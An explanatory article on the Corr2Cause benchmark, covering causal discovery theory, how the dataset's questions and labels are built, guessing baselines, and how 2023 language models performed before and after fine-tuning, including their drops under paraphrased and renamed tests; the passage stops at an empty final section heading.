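# Corr2Cause: testing whether language models can infer causation from correlation

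## Which causal conclusions follow from correlations

Corr2Cause is a task and dataset for testing whether a language model can work out which causal claims follow from a list of correlations. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that seventeen existing models scored close to chance on it. Models that the researchers then trained on such questions did far better, but they did much worse when the researchers reworded the questions or renamed the variables.

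Zhijing Jin wrote the paper with seven co-authors. They worked at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, ETH Zürich, Meta AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the universities of Hong Kong and Michigan. The paper began as an internship project at Meta AI involving Jin, Spencer Poff and Mona Diab. It first appeared in June 2023, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published it in 2024. Jin was then a doctoral student under two of the co-authors, Bernhard Schölkopf and Mrinmaya Sachan. The study became a chapter of Jin's thesis, *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2024). Jin now directs the Jinesis AI Lab at the University of Toronto, which dates its formal founding to December 2024.

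Corr2Cause tests formal causal reasoning, which means deriving causal conclusions from rules that hold whatever the variables stand for. For example, people don't need to know what A and B are to know that a correlation between them does not establish that A causes B. Earlier tests of language models mostly concerned everyday causes that people learn from experience, such as that touching a hot stove burns, and these may have appeared in a model's training text. Corr2Cause uses letters for its variables, so only the rules can help. The rules come from causal discovery, the study of how far observation without experiment can reveal causes.

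### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, in which no route along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has the example of a gas grill. The knob controls the gas level, the gas level and the igniter together determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat:

knob → gas level → flame → meat, with a further arrow igniter → flame.

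The gas level and the igniter are *parents* of the flame. The knob is an *ancestor* of the flame but not a parent, because the arrows lead from it to the flame only indirectly. The flame is a *mediator* between the gas level and the meat, since it passes the effect on. It is also a *collider* of the gas level and the igniter, meaning their common effect. A *confounder* is a common cause. In an example from Jin and colleagues, hot weather raises both ice cream sales and attendance at swimming pools.

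An arrow stands for a prediction about experiments. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) explain in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* that X → Y means that if an experimenter holds every other variable in the graph fixed, X and Y will vary together when the experimenter forces X to vary, but not when the experimenter forces Y to vary. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the graph contains. If the graph leaves out the gas level, for example, the knob becomes a direct cause of the flame.

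### Chain, fork and collider

Two variables A and B are independent when knowing the value of one does not help predict the other, so P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B). Corr2Cause uses "correlated" broadly, for any two variables that are not independent. A and B are conditionally independent given C when they are independent once the value of C is known, so P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C). Three small patterns show how causal arrows produce these relations.

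In a chain, A → C → B, A and B are correlated, but the correlation disappears once C is known. For example, if a knob controls the gas level and the gas level controls the flame, someone who knows the gas level learns nothing more about the flame from looking at the knob.

A fork, A ← C → B, behaves the same way. Ice cream sales and pool attendance rise and fall together over a summer, but if temperature is all that connects them, the correlation disappears among days with the same temperature.

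The collider, A → C ← B, reverses the pattern. A and B are independent, but they become dependent once C is known. The online essay *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* illustrates this with a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent. Someone who hears the alarm puts the probability of a burglar at 63%, but lowers it to about 2% after learning that there has been an earthquake, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. Learning of an effect of the alarm, such as a neighbour's phone call, would also make burglaries and earthquakes dependent.

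The rule of *d-separation* extends these patterns to graphs of any size. A set S of variables blocks a path between two other variables if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. If S blocks every path between the two variables, it d-separates them.

So far this is a fact about diagrams. Two assumptions connect it to data. According to the *Markov condition*, variables that S d-separates in the causal graph are independent given S. An equivalent formulation is that each variable, given its parents, is independent of everything except its own descendants, and the joint probability then splits into one factor per variable:

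P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

The condition can fail when the variables are badly chosen. For example, if one variable is the sum of X and Y and another is the sum of Y and Z, the two will correlate because both include Y, even though neither causes the other.

*Faithfulness* is the converse assumption, that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Without it, a missing correlation would not show that an arrow is missing. Suppose each unit of A directly lowers C by two units but also raises B by one, and each unit of B raises C by two. The two effects cancel, so A and C are uncorrelated even though A causes C by two routes. A slight change in any one of the three numbers would restore the correlation. Cosma Shalizi, in *Graphical Causal Models*, says such a cancellation would take an "elaborate conspiracy" among the probabilities.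 A proof for linear models shows that the parameter settings that produce it have measure zero, so parameters picked at random from a continuous range would practically never cancel exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore presents faithfulness as a principle of method, a reason to prefer a graph that explains an independence over one that merely permits it.

### Two cases with three variables

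With both assumptions in hand, and with no causes outside the variables listed, some lists of correlations settle the direction of an arrow.

Suppose that A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. Variables with an arrow between them cannot be independent if faithfulness holds, so there is no arrow between A and B. There must be one between A and C, because otherwise A would have no arrows at all and, by the Markov condition, could not correlate with C. The same argument puts an arrow between B and C. That leaves four graphs:

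- A → C → B
- A ← C ← B
- A ← C → B
- A → C ← B

In the two chains and the fork, nothing blocks the path from A to B, so A and B would correlate. Since they do not, only the collider A → C ← B remains. It follows, without any intervention, that A and B each directly cause C and so have a common effect.

If all three pairs instead correlate, and A and C are independent given B, there is no arrow between A and C, because conditioning on other variables cannot make two variables independent if an arrow joins them. The correlations again require the other two links. This time the collider A → B ← C is ruled out, because it would make A and C uncorrelated. That leaves the chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C, and the fork A ← B → C.

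Nothing in the probabilities can narrow these down further. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, give the reason, which needs only Bayes' rule. Because P(A) P(B | A) and P(B) P(A | B) are both equal to P(A, B), one can rewrite the factors of one graph as the factors of another:

P(A) P(B | A) P(C | B) = P(B) P(A | B) P(C | B) = P(C) P(B | C) P(A | B).

The left-hand expression corresponds to A → B → C, the middle one to the fork A ← B → C, and the right-hand one to A ← B ← C. The three graphs can produce exactly the same distributions, so a larger sample does not help tell them apart.

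Corr2Cause counts a hypothesis as valid only if it holds in every graph compatible with the premise. "A directly causes B" is not valid, because it is true in A → B → C but false in the other two graphs. "B directly causes A" is true in two of the three graphs, so it is not valid either. Valid hypotheses include "A does not directly cause C" and "B is not a common effect of A and C".

### Equivalence classes

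The two chains and the fork make up an *equivalence class*: all the causal graphs that imply the same independences and that correlations therefore cannot tell apart. The collider is in a class of its own. Verma and Pearl found a simple test for membership. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders among those whose two causes have no link between them. (The restriction matters. If an arrow also joins the two causes, they correlate anyway, and the tell-tale independence is gone.)

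Applied to three labelled variables, the test sorts the 25 possible graphs into 11 classes.

| Links among A, B and C | Number of classes | Graphs in each class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 3 | 2 |
| Two, meeting in a collider | 3 | 1 |
| Two, forming a chain or fork | 3 | 3 |
| Three | 1 | 6 |

The bottom row is the least informative. When all three pairs correlate and no correlation disappears given the third variable, six graphs fit, and they don't agree on the direction of any arrow. Psychologists meet this case very often, and Cintron and Thoemmes (2026) show in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class* that the size of an estimated effect can mislead there. They take correlations of 0.10 between A and B, 0.47 between B and C, and 0.74 between A and C. If A affects C both directly and through B, the effect through B is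 a negligible 0.04. If the arrow between B and C is reversed, the effect of A on B through C is 0.65. Both models reproduce the correlations perfectly, so the larger effect is not evidence for the second model.

Correlations single out one graph only when its Markov equivalence class contains no others. Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted the classes by computer for up to ten variables. At three variables 36% of classes contain a single graph, and at ten variables 27.5% do. These percentages somewhat overstate how often a graph can be identified, because large classes hold most of the graphs. Only about 7% of all graphs on ten variables are alone in their class. But the average class at that size has fewer than four members, and an arrow that points the same way in all of them can be inferred as securely as if there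 were only one.

### The PC algorithm

Drawing every possible graph and eliminating those that don't fit works for three variables but soon becomes impractical as more are added. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, finds the equivalence class directly, and Jin and colleagues based the design of Corr2Cause on it. Glymour and colleagues explain the algorithm using a graph that adds one variable to the collider above: A → C ← B and C → D. Someone who doesn't know the graph has only the independences it implies: A is independent of B, and both A and B are independent of D given C.

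1. *Start fully connected.* Link every pair without direction, which gives six links: A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D and C–D.
2. *Remove links.* Delete the link between any two variables that are independent, first without conditions, then given one other variable, then given two. A–B goes at once. A–D and B–D go when C is the condition. No condition makes the remaining pairs independent, so A–C, B–C and C–D stay.
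3. *Orient the colliders.* Look for two unlinked variables that share a neighbour. A and B share C, and they were independent without any knowledge of C, so C must be their common effect: A → C ← B. A and D also share C, but there it took knowledge of C to make them independent, which rules out a collider.
4. *Propagate the directions.* The link C–D still has no arrowhead. If it pointed from D to C, then A → C ← D would be a collider, and step 3 has just excluded that. So C → D.

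The procedure recovers the original graph, including the direction of every arrow. The correlation between C and D alone doesn't show which is the cause, so the direction of the last arrow has to come from how A and B are connected to the rest of the graph. In other cases, a link still has no arrowhead at the end of the procedure, which means the class contains graphs with the arrow in each direction.

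With real data, each removal in step 2 depends on a statistical test that can be wrong, and the algorithm is guaranteed to find the right class only as the sample size approaches infinity. Corr2Cause avoids this problem because its premises state the independences outright, leaving only deduction. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) calls finding a graph from such statements "natural language causal discovery", to distinguish it from statistical causal discovery.

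### A single correlation and a pattern of correlations

A correlation between two variables does not, on its own, show that one causes the other. If A correlates with B and there are no other variables, A → B and B → A fit equally well. If there may be others, a confounder fits too, as with the ice cream and the swimming pools. A third variable can make a causal conclusion possible. In one of the examples Jin and colleagues use to illustrate their task, eating junk food and watching television each correlate with obesity but not with each other. This is the collider case, so by the reasoning above, junk food is a cause of obesity.

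Readers would be right to doubt that conclusion from three correlations alone, because it assumes that nothing outside the list is at work. Suppose an unlisted factor, such as stress, leads people to eat junk food and separately makes them gain weight. Junk food could then correlate with obesity without causing it, and still have no correlation with television. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, once hidden common causes are possible, the collider is no longer the only structure that fits its pattern of correlations. Every premise in Corr2Cause therefore begins by stipulating a closed system of variables. Under that stipulation, together with the Markov condition and faithfulness, the inference from the three correlations to "A directly causes C" is sound.

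## How the test questions are built and scored

Every Corr2Cause question has a premise and a hypothesis, and a program has worked out in advance whether the hypothesis follows. Sgouritsa and colleagues quote a short example. Its premise begins "Suppose there is a closed system of 3 variables, A, B and C", then lists their statistical relations: "A correlates with C. B correlates with C. However, A is independent of B." The hypothesis is "A directly causes C". The relations in the premise form the collider pattern, so the hypothesis is valid.

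### From causal graphs to questions

Jin and colleagues began with the graphs and derived the text from them, in five steps.

1. *List the graphs.* For each number of variables from two to six, a program draws every graph whose arrows all run from an earlier variable to a later one, which rules out cycles. Three variables give 2³ = 8 graphs and six give 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Many of these differ only in the names of the variables. For example, A → B with C unconnected has the same shape as B → C with A unconnected. Keeping one graph of each shape leaves 6,325.
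2. *Group them into equivalence classes.* The program uses d-separation to find the independences each graph implies, and groups the graphs that share them. This gives 2,376 classes, with an average of 2.66 graphs in each.
3. *Write the premise.* Each class gets one premise, which lists its correlations and independences in English.
4. *Pose the hypotheses.* For every pair of variables, the program fills in six templates. For A and B, two of them concern direct causes ("A directly causes B" and "B directly causes A"). Two concern indirect causes ("A causes something else which causes B" and "B is a cause for A, but not a direct one"). The last two assert that A and B have at least one collider, or at least one confounder.
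5. *Label them.* A hypothesis is valid if it holds in every graph of the class, and otherwise invalid.

The paper's introduction describes a stricter rule than the one in step 5, because it requires the correlations to fit a single graph. Suppose the premise fits A → C ← B plus a link between A and D that could point either way. A directly causes C in both possible graphs, so the hypothesis that A directly causes C is valid under step 5.

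All six templates assert a causal relation, so "invalid" covers both hypotheses that are false in every graph and those that are true in only some. In the collider pattern above, "C directly causes A" is impossible. If A and B are the only variables and they correlate, "A directly causes B" is possible but unproven. Answering "no" to either earns the same credit. Jin, Liu and colleagues' code repository also offers a three-label version that separates "contradiction" from "neutral", but the main data use two labels.

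### The three-variable questions

A pair of variables gets six hypotheses, and N variables form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so each class yields 3N(N − 1) questions.

| Variables | Distinct graphs | Classes | Questions per class | Questions | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 0% |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 90 | 3.33% |
| 4 | 31 | 20 | 36 | 720 | 7.50% |
| 5 | 302 | 142 | 60 | 8,520 | 13.01% |
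| 6 | 5,984 | 2,207 | 90 | 198,630 | 18.85% |
| Total | 6,325 | 2,376 | | 207,972 | 18.57% |

The three-variable row is small enough to check by hand. Three labelled variables have 25 graphs in 11 classes. If graphs that differ only in their variable names are counted as one, there are 6 graphs in 5 classes.

- *No correlations.* There are no arrows, so all 18 hypotheses are false.
- *One correlated pair.* The arrow could point either way, so nothing is valid.
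- *Chain or fork.* Three graphs fit, and no positive hypothesis is true in all of them.
- *All three pairs linked.* Six graphs fit, and again no positive hypothesis is true in all of them.
- *Collider.* Only A → C ← B fits. "A directly causes C", "B directly causes C" and "There exists at least one collider of A and B" are valid, and the other 15 hypotheses are false.

Three valid hypotheses out of 90 is 3.33%, which matches the published figure.

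### Size and versions

The current version, 2.0, has 207,972 questions. Jin gives the split as 205,734 for training, 1,076 for development (choosing settings during training) and 1,162 for testing. Six-variable questions make up 95% of the whole but only 45% of the test set, because the researchers capped the number of test questions for each variable count. They kept all the two- and three-variable questions out of training.

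Version 1.0 had 415,944 questions, many of them duplicates, because it included the templates for each pair of variables in both orders. "A is a parent of B" and "B is a child of A" both became "A directly causes B", and a collider of A and B is also a collider of B and A. Removing the duplicates halved the dataset without changing the share of valid answers. The 2023 scores come from the original test set of 2,246 questions, and the researchers expected almost the same scores without the duplicates.

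The premises get longer quickly as variables are added, from an average of 52 tokens (words or pieces of words) for three variables to 435 for six. The hypotheses average about 11 tokens regardless of the number of variables.

### F1 and the scores that guessing earns

In the original test set, 342 of the 2,246 questions, or 15.23%, have the answer "valid". A program that always answers "no" is therefore right 84.77% of the time without finding a single valid hypothesis. For this reason the study's main score is F1, which combines two other measures. *Precision* is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of valid hypotheses to which it answers "yes":

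F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The always-"no" program has a recall of zero, so its F1 is zero.

Guessing "yes" at random with probability q gives a precision of about 15.23% whatever q is, and a recall of q. The expected F1 is then roughly 2 × 0.1523 × q / (0.1523 + q), which rises with q. It is about 23.3% when q is 0.5 and 26.4% when every answer is "yes". Jin and colleagues list neither score among their baselines, but both follow from the share of valid answers.

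| Way of guessing | Accuracy | F1 | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 84.77 | 0 | published |
| "Proportional" random guesses | 71.46 | 13.5 | published |
| "Uniform" random guesses | 62.78 | 20.38 | published |
| Fair coin | 50 | 23.3 | calculated |
| Always "yes" | 15.23 | 26.4 | calculated |
| "Yes" to collider hypotheses only | 78.9 | 33.8 | calculated |

The paper says its "uniform" baseline gives each answer half the time, but the baseline's recall is only 31.29%, and its precision and recall together imply that it answered "yes" to about 708 questions, or 32%. The baseline probably picked evenly among three labels, only one of which means "valid", because the repository's data has three labels and its sample training command sets the number of classes to three. The baseline's published score is six points below what a model can get by answering "yes" to every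 question.

The last row of the table is a harder baseline to beat that also ignores the premise. It answers "yes" to every collider hypothesis and "no" to everything else. The paper breaks down some models' scores by type of hypothesis, which lets us work out how many of each type are valid. Of the 373 collider hypotheses, 121 (32%) are valid, compared with 15–17% for direct causes, 10% for confounders and 7–9% for indirect causes. The rule has a precision of 32.4%, a recall of 35.4% and an F1 of 33.8. The best of the seventeen existing models has a slightly lower F1, so a score in the low thirties is no evidence that a model has used the premise.

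Chance levels are nearly the same in version 2.0. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested newer models on its 1,162 questions. The reported scores imply that the correct answer is "yes" for 180 of the questions (15.5%), so always answering "yes" would get an F1 score of 26.8.

### How well the test isolates formal causal reasoning

The design has clear advantages for testing formal causal reasoning. The variables are letters, and the dataset uses only 65 distinct tokens. The labels come from a procedure that anyone can rerun, and don't depend on human annotators' judgement. But some questions need assumptions or definitions that their text leaves out.

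One of these is faithfulness. The premises stipulate a closed system, but they don't rule out effects that exactly cancel. For instance, if A affects B both directly and through C, and the two effects cancel, the correlations match the example at the start of this section, but B causes nothing. A model that rejected "B directly causes C" because of this possibility would be marked wrong, so a solver has to know the conventions of causal discovery.

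The wording of the templates is a more serious problem. The graph A → C ← B, with C → D and A → D, has two independences: A from B, and B from D given A and C. These fix the direction of every arrow, so every hypothesis about the graph should have a clear answer.

- *"A causes something else which causes D."* In ordinary English this is true, because A causes C and C causes D. Jin and colleagues exclude direct causes from this relation, and A is also a direct cause of D, so under their definition the hypothesis is invalid. They treat "A is a cause for D, but not a direct one" as equivalent, although that sentence is plainly false here. The prompts that Sgouritsa and colleagues wrote for the task check only whether some variable lies between the two, so a model that followed them would answer "yes".
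- *B and C have a common effect.* D is an effect of both, since B affects it through C. But the paper defines a collider as a variable with a direct arrow from each, so the hypothesis is invalid.
- *A and C have a common effect.* D has an arrow from each, so this one is valid. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar define a collider more narrowly, requiring that no link join its two causes, and by their definition D would not count.

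None of these papers reports how many labels depend on such readings. Questions about direct causes, a third of the total, don't have this problem.

The meaning of "correlates" is also uncertain. In the paper's account, a premise lists two variables as correlated only if no condition can make them independent. The premise for a chain A → B → C would then leave out the correlation between A and C. The released questions seem to use the word in its ordinary sense. One worked example from Sgouritsa and colleagues, written in the dataset's format, lists A and C as both correlated and independent given B. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar instruct models to link all correlated variables and then remove a link wherever the premise states an independence. The second step would be unnecessary under the paper's definition. The labels are the same either way, because the independences determine the class.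 But under the paper's definition, the listed correlations are already the links, so the premise gives the result of the first half of the PC algorithm.

In a case study, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 turn about 200 abstract questions into everyday stories, one of which breaks the closed-system rule. In that story, ice cream sales and swimming pool attendance form a closed system of two variables, which rules out any outside cause, but the explanation gives hot weather as a possible cause of both. The answer, that ice cream sales needn't affect pool attendance, is still correct, because attendance could be causing the sales. The mistake affects no scores, because these stories are not part of the main test. It does illustrate why the researchers used letters, since familiar names make it easy to bring in outside knowledge even when the rules exclude it.

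Stock phrases and variable letters can also reveal answers. The researchers looked for short phrases that predict the label and found that "a cause for" and "A causes something" are associated with invalid hypotheses. They designed their two altered test sets, which reword the hypotheses and rename the variables, to disrupt such cues. The order of the letters may be another cue. Step 1 draws arrows only from earlier variables to later ones, and the paper does not mention shuffling the names afterwards. If the released questions keep that order, a hypothesis in which a later letter causes an earlier one can never be valid, and a trained model could learn to reject it without reading the premise.

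For trained models, it also matters whether the test reuses premises from the training data. Each six-variable premise comes with 90 hypotheses, and a model trained on some of them might have an advantage on the rest. According to the paper, the researchers drew the test questions for the larger sizes at random, which would put most premises in both the training and test sets, but the published counts suggest otherwise. The original test set has 144 four-variable questions, exactly as many as two premises supplied in version 1.0, and Sgouritsa and colleagues report that none of them is valid. A random draw would produce that result less than once in 100,000 tries. The six types of hypothesis also appear between 373 and 375 times each, which is far more even than chance would produce. Both facts are consistent with a test set taken from the full list in blocks of consecutive questions, in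 which case most test premises never appear in training. A premise at the end of a block could still be in both sets, and only a row-by-row comparison of the released files would show whether any is.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is limited to graphs with at most six variables and no hidden causes. They suggest that a harder version could use the Fast Causal Inference algorithm, a relative of PC that allows for hidden confounders. It would need new labels as well as new questions, because even the inference from the collider pattern fails when hidden causes are possible.

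## What the 2023 models could do, before and after training

In two experiments, Jin and colleagues used these questions to measure how well existing language models did without training on the task and how much training improved them.

### Models without training on the task

The first experiment covered seventeen models. Eleven generate text. Nine of these are from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3 Ada to GPT-4, and the other two are the open models LLaMA and Alpaca. All eleven received the premise and the hypothesis, with an instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No". The remaining six models, such as BART MNLI, are smaller classifiers already trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Corr2Cause questions have the same form, so these models needed no prompt.

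The table gives a selection of the results. The last column follows from the published scores.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART MNLI | 33.38 | 31.59 | 35.38 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 29.08 | 20.92 | 47.66 | 35% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 27.82 | 16.57 | 86.55 | 80% |
| LLaMA | 26.81 | 15.50 | 99.42 | 98% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 26.43 | 15.23 | 100 | 100% |
| RoBERTa MNLI | 22.79 | 34.73 | 16.96 | 7% |
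| GPT-3.5 | 21.69 | 17.79 | 27.78 | 24% |
| GPT-3 Ada | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

GPT-3 Curie answered "yes" to every question, and GPT-3 Ada always answered "no". Seven models scored higher than Curie, but only GPT-4 and BART MNLI did clearly better, as the other five beat it by less than a point and a half.

Even BART MNLI's lead may have little to do with causal reasoning. It answered "yes" 383 times, and 121 of those answers were correct. The test contains 373 collider hypotheses, of which 121 are valid, so a model that accepted all 373, plus ten invalid hypotheses of other types, would get the same scores. This could be a coincidence, since the paper does not break down BART MNLI's answers by type. It does so for RoBERTa MNLI, a similar classifier, and all 58 of that model's correct "yes" answers were to collider hypotheses.

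For GPT-4, the published breakdown is detailed enough to recover the number of answers of each kind.

| Type of hypothesis | Questions | Valid | "Yes" answers | Correct "yes" answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause (both templates) | 750 | 123 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "A causes something else which causes B" | 375 | 33 | 32 | 10 | 30.77 |
| "B is a cause for A, but not a direct one" | 375 | 28 | 98 | 17 | 26.98 |
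| Collider | 373 | 121 | 328 | 99 | 44.10 |
| Confounder | 373 | 37 | 321 | 37 | 20.67 |

GPT-4 never accepted a hypothesis that one variable directly causes another. On confounders, it accepted all 37 valid hypotheses but also 284 invalid ones, so its accuracy was 23.86%. Its best F1 was on colliders, but always answering "yes" would have scored higher there, at 49.0. Its answers evidently depended a great deal on how the hypothesis was phrased. It said "yes" to 9% of the hypotheses in one template for indirect causes and 26% in the other, though the two templates are meant to express the same relation.

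Unclear questions probably don't explain the zero on direct causes, because those templates are the least ambiguous. GPT-4 may have applied the maxim that correlation does not imply causation to every case, even where the pattern of correlations does show whether one variable causes another.

The prompt also made the task harder than necessary by asking for a one-word answer, which left the models no room to work through a long premise in writing. Jin and colleagues therefore tried a better prompt on GPT-3.5, chosen because it was relatively cheap. The new prompt described the model as an expert in causal inference, gave one example for each answer, and ended with "Let's think step by step." F1 rose from 21.69 to 25.44, still below the score for always answering "yes". Recall rose from 27.78% to 48.11% while precision slipped from 17.79% to 17.29%, so GPT-3.5 was answering "yes" more readily,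 but those answers were no more likely to be correct. The researchers did not test this prompt on GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would have helped the strongest model of the time.

### Models trained on the task

For the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a different set of seventeen models on the training questions, which number about 206,000 without duplicates. The models included four sizes of GPT-3, several versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA, and the classifiers BERT and RoBERTa, both with and without earlier training on MNLI. The researchers trained the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with its default settings. They trained BERT and RoBERTa themselves, usually for about ten passes through the data, and chose the settings using the development set.

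Scores rose sharply after training. RoBERTa-Large MNLI reached an F1 of 94.74, identifying 333 of the 342 valid hypotheses and wrongly accepting only 28 invalid ones. Its F1 was lowest for colliders, at 92.19, and highest for confounders, at 98.67. Earlier training on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, also helped. BERT-Base scored 69.29 without it and 89.88 with it.

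The models can't have got these scores by memorising answers, because the test questions are not in the training set. The counts in the test set suggest that most of the test premises are missing from the training set too. If so, the models had learned something that carries over to new causal graphs, though it may not have been the rules of causal discovery.

### Cues in the wording

Jin and colleagues looked for phrases of up to four words that give away the label. They ranked the phrases by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a phrase and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

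PMI = log [P(phrase, label) / (P(phrase) × P(label))].

The ten phrases with the largest difference between the two labels are all associated with "invalid". They include "a cause for", "A causes something", "a direct one" and "for D". All ten come from the two templates for indirect causes, whose hypotheses are valid least often. A model could therefore learn to answer "invalid" more often when one of these phrases appears.

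The published values can't be ordinary PMI. About 81% of labels are "invalid", so PMI with that label can't exceed log(1/0.81), roughly 0.3 even in base 2, but the paper gives 1.69 for "a cause". The ranking may still be right, since the low share of valid indirect causes confirms its direction.

Cues like these could explain only a small part of the trained models' success. They help a model reject hypotheses, but F1 depends on finding the valid ones, and a rule based only on the type of hypothesis scores no higher than the low thirties in F1. Still, the analysis gave the researchers a reason to test whether the models relied on particular words and letters, and they built two altered test sets to do so.

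### Rewording and renaming

The paraphrase test rewords the hypothesis and leaves the premise unchanged. For example, "A directly causes B" becomes "A directly affects B", and both templates for indirect causes become "A influences B through some mediator(s)", with the letters in the appropriate order. The renaming test keeps the wording but reverses the alphabet, so that A, B and C become Z, Y and X. The researchers did no further training before running either test.

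| Fine-tuned model | Original F1 | Paraphrased | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.74 | 55.45 | 67.87 |
| RoBERTa-Base MNLI | 94.27 | 57.42 | 62.83 |
| BERT-Base MNLI | 89.88 | 65.56 | 31.50 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.10 | 65.05 | 60.20 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.52 | 65.01 | 46.96 |
| BERT-Base | 69.29 | 61.13 | 35.20 |

Every model got worse on both tests. Under renaming, GPT2-Large dropped the most, from 94.29 to 31.99. Under paraphrasing, the largest drop in the paper's table is 40.68 points, for LLaMA2-7B. The paper's text and Jin's thesis instead give the largest drop as 39.29 points, which is the figure for RoBERTa-Large MNLI. That was correct in the first version of the paper, which covered only twelve fine-tuned models, and the researchers seem not to have updated it when they added five more.

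Rewording also removed most of the differences between models. Those first twelve models scored from 69 to 95 on the original questions, but only from 55 to 67 on the paraphrased ones. BERT-Base, which had the lowest original score of the twelve, lost just eight points. Much of the best models' advantage apparently depended on the exact templates.

The researchers broke down RoBERTa-Large MNLI's results under renaming by type of hypothesis.

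| Type of hypothesis | Original F1 | Renamed F1 | Renamed precision | Renamed recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A directly causes B" | 96.18 | 74.80 | 79.31 | 70.77 |
| "B directly causes A" | 95.73 | 73.39 | 78.43 | 68.97 |
| "A causes something else which causes B" | 93.94 | 45.45 | 90.91 | 30.30 |
| "B is a cause for A, but not a direct one" | 96.55 | 29.41 | 83.33 | 17.86 |
| Collider | 92.19 | 70.70 | 75.00 | 66.90 |
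| Confounder | 98.67 | 70.42 | 73.53 | 67.57 |

Performance suffered most on questions about indirect causes, almost entirely because the model missed valid hypotheses. It answered "yes" to only 17 of these 750 questions. Fifteen of those answers were right, but it missed the other 46 valid hypotheses. These questions also use the templates that contain the cues for "invalid", so the model may have fallen back on a learned bias towards "no" when the letters were unfamiliar.

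The order of the letters may also have contributed to the losses. If the questions keep the order in which the program drew its arrows, every cause in the training data comes before its effect in the alphabet, and renaming reverses this. A model that had learned to treat the earlier letter as the cause would then reject valid causal claims, while its answers about colliders and confounders would suffer less because the order of the two letters doesn't matter there. This fits the losses on indirect causes but not the rest of the table, where scores fell by 21–22 points on direct causes and 28 on confounders.

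### From the drops to a lack of skill

Later researchers differ in how strongly they interpret these results. Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025), in *Structured Thinking Matters*, write that the fine-tuned model has no robust strategy for causal inference and has "likely memorized superficial cues". Sgouritsa and colleagues conclude that the models "had not robustly learned the causal skill", and Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar see the failure under renaming as a reason to look beyond fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues themselves say that the models can perform causal inference only when names and wording resemble those in the training set.

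The argument from the drops to a lack of skill has three premises:

1. The alterations leave the meaning of the questions unchanged.
2. A model with the skill would do equally well on questions with the same meaning.
3. The models did much worse.

The scores establish the third premise. The first is true of the renaming test, since swapping letters consistently cannot change which conclusions follow. It is not always true of the paraphrase test. In the earlier four-variable graph, where A causes D both directly and through C, "A is a cause for D, but not a direct one" is false, but its paraphrase, "A influences D through some mediator(s)", is true. Both test sets still give the answer as "invalid", so a model that understood the new sentence and reasoned correctly would be marked wrong. No one has reported how many questions have this problem. Such questions are unlikely to account for drops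 of up to 40 points on their own, but they make the size of the drops an unreliable measure of missing skill.

The renaming test is better evidence than the paraphrasing test that the models had learned something other than the general rules of causal discovery. Someone might know those rules and still misread an unfamiliar phrase, and a small classifier trained on six sentence templates may fail to connect "influences" with "causes". But formal causal reasoning does not depend on what the variables are called, so if changing A to Z changes a model's answer, the model did not reach both answers by applying the rules correctly.

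The models may still have learned something about the task. All the altered scores are above 26.4, the score for always answering "yes". This means little for the lowest scores, since BERT-Base MNLI's 31.50 and GPT2-Large's 31.99 are both below 33.8, the score for accepting only collider hypotheses. But RoBERTa-Large MNLI could hardly have done as well as it did without using the premise. After renaming, 77% of its "yes" answers were correct (207 of 268), on a test where only 15% of the hypotheses are valid.

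It is less clear how the model used the premise, because F1 scores don't show whether it applied some of the rules or followed a rougher procedure that often gives the same answer. For example, two variables that the premise calls independent can't have an arrow between them, so a model could rule out many direct causes just by searching for the sentence that mentions both letters.

The training data limit the conclusion further. Every hypothesis used one of six templates, and every variable had a letter from A to F, whereas the renaming test uses U to Z. A procedure that depended on the familiar letters and phrases would have done as well in training as a more general one. The experiment therefore shows what a model learns from narrow examples. To find out whether fine-tuning can teach the skill at all, the researchers would have had to vary the names and wording during training and then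 test the models on others. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) varied names this way in a simpler causal task, and its models coped with longer names than any they had been trained on.

Jin and colleagues recommend that anyone who fine-tunes a model on Corr2Cause report results on the altered tests as well as the original one. They consider the benchmark best suited to models that have never seen the dataset, and cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

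## What later models and methods show about reasoning

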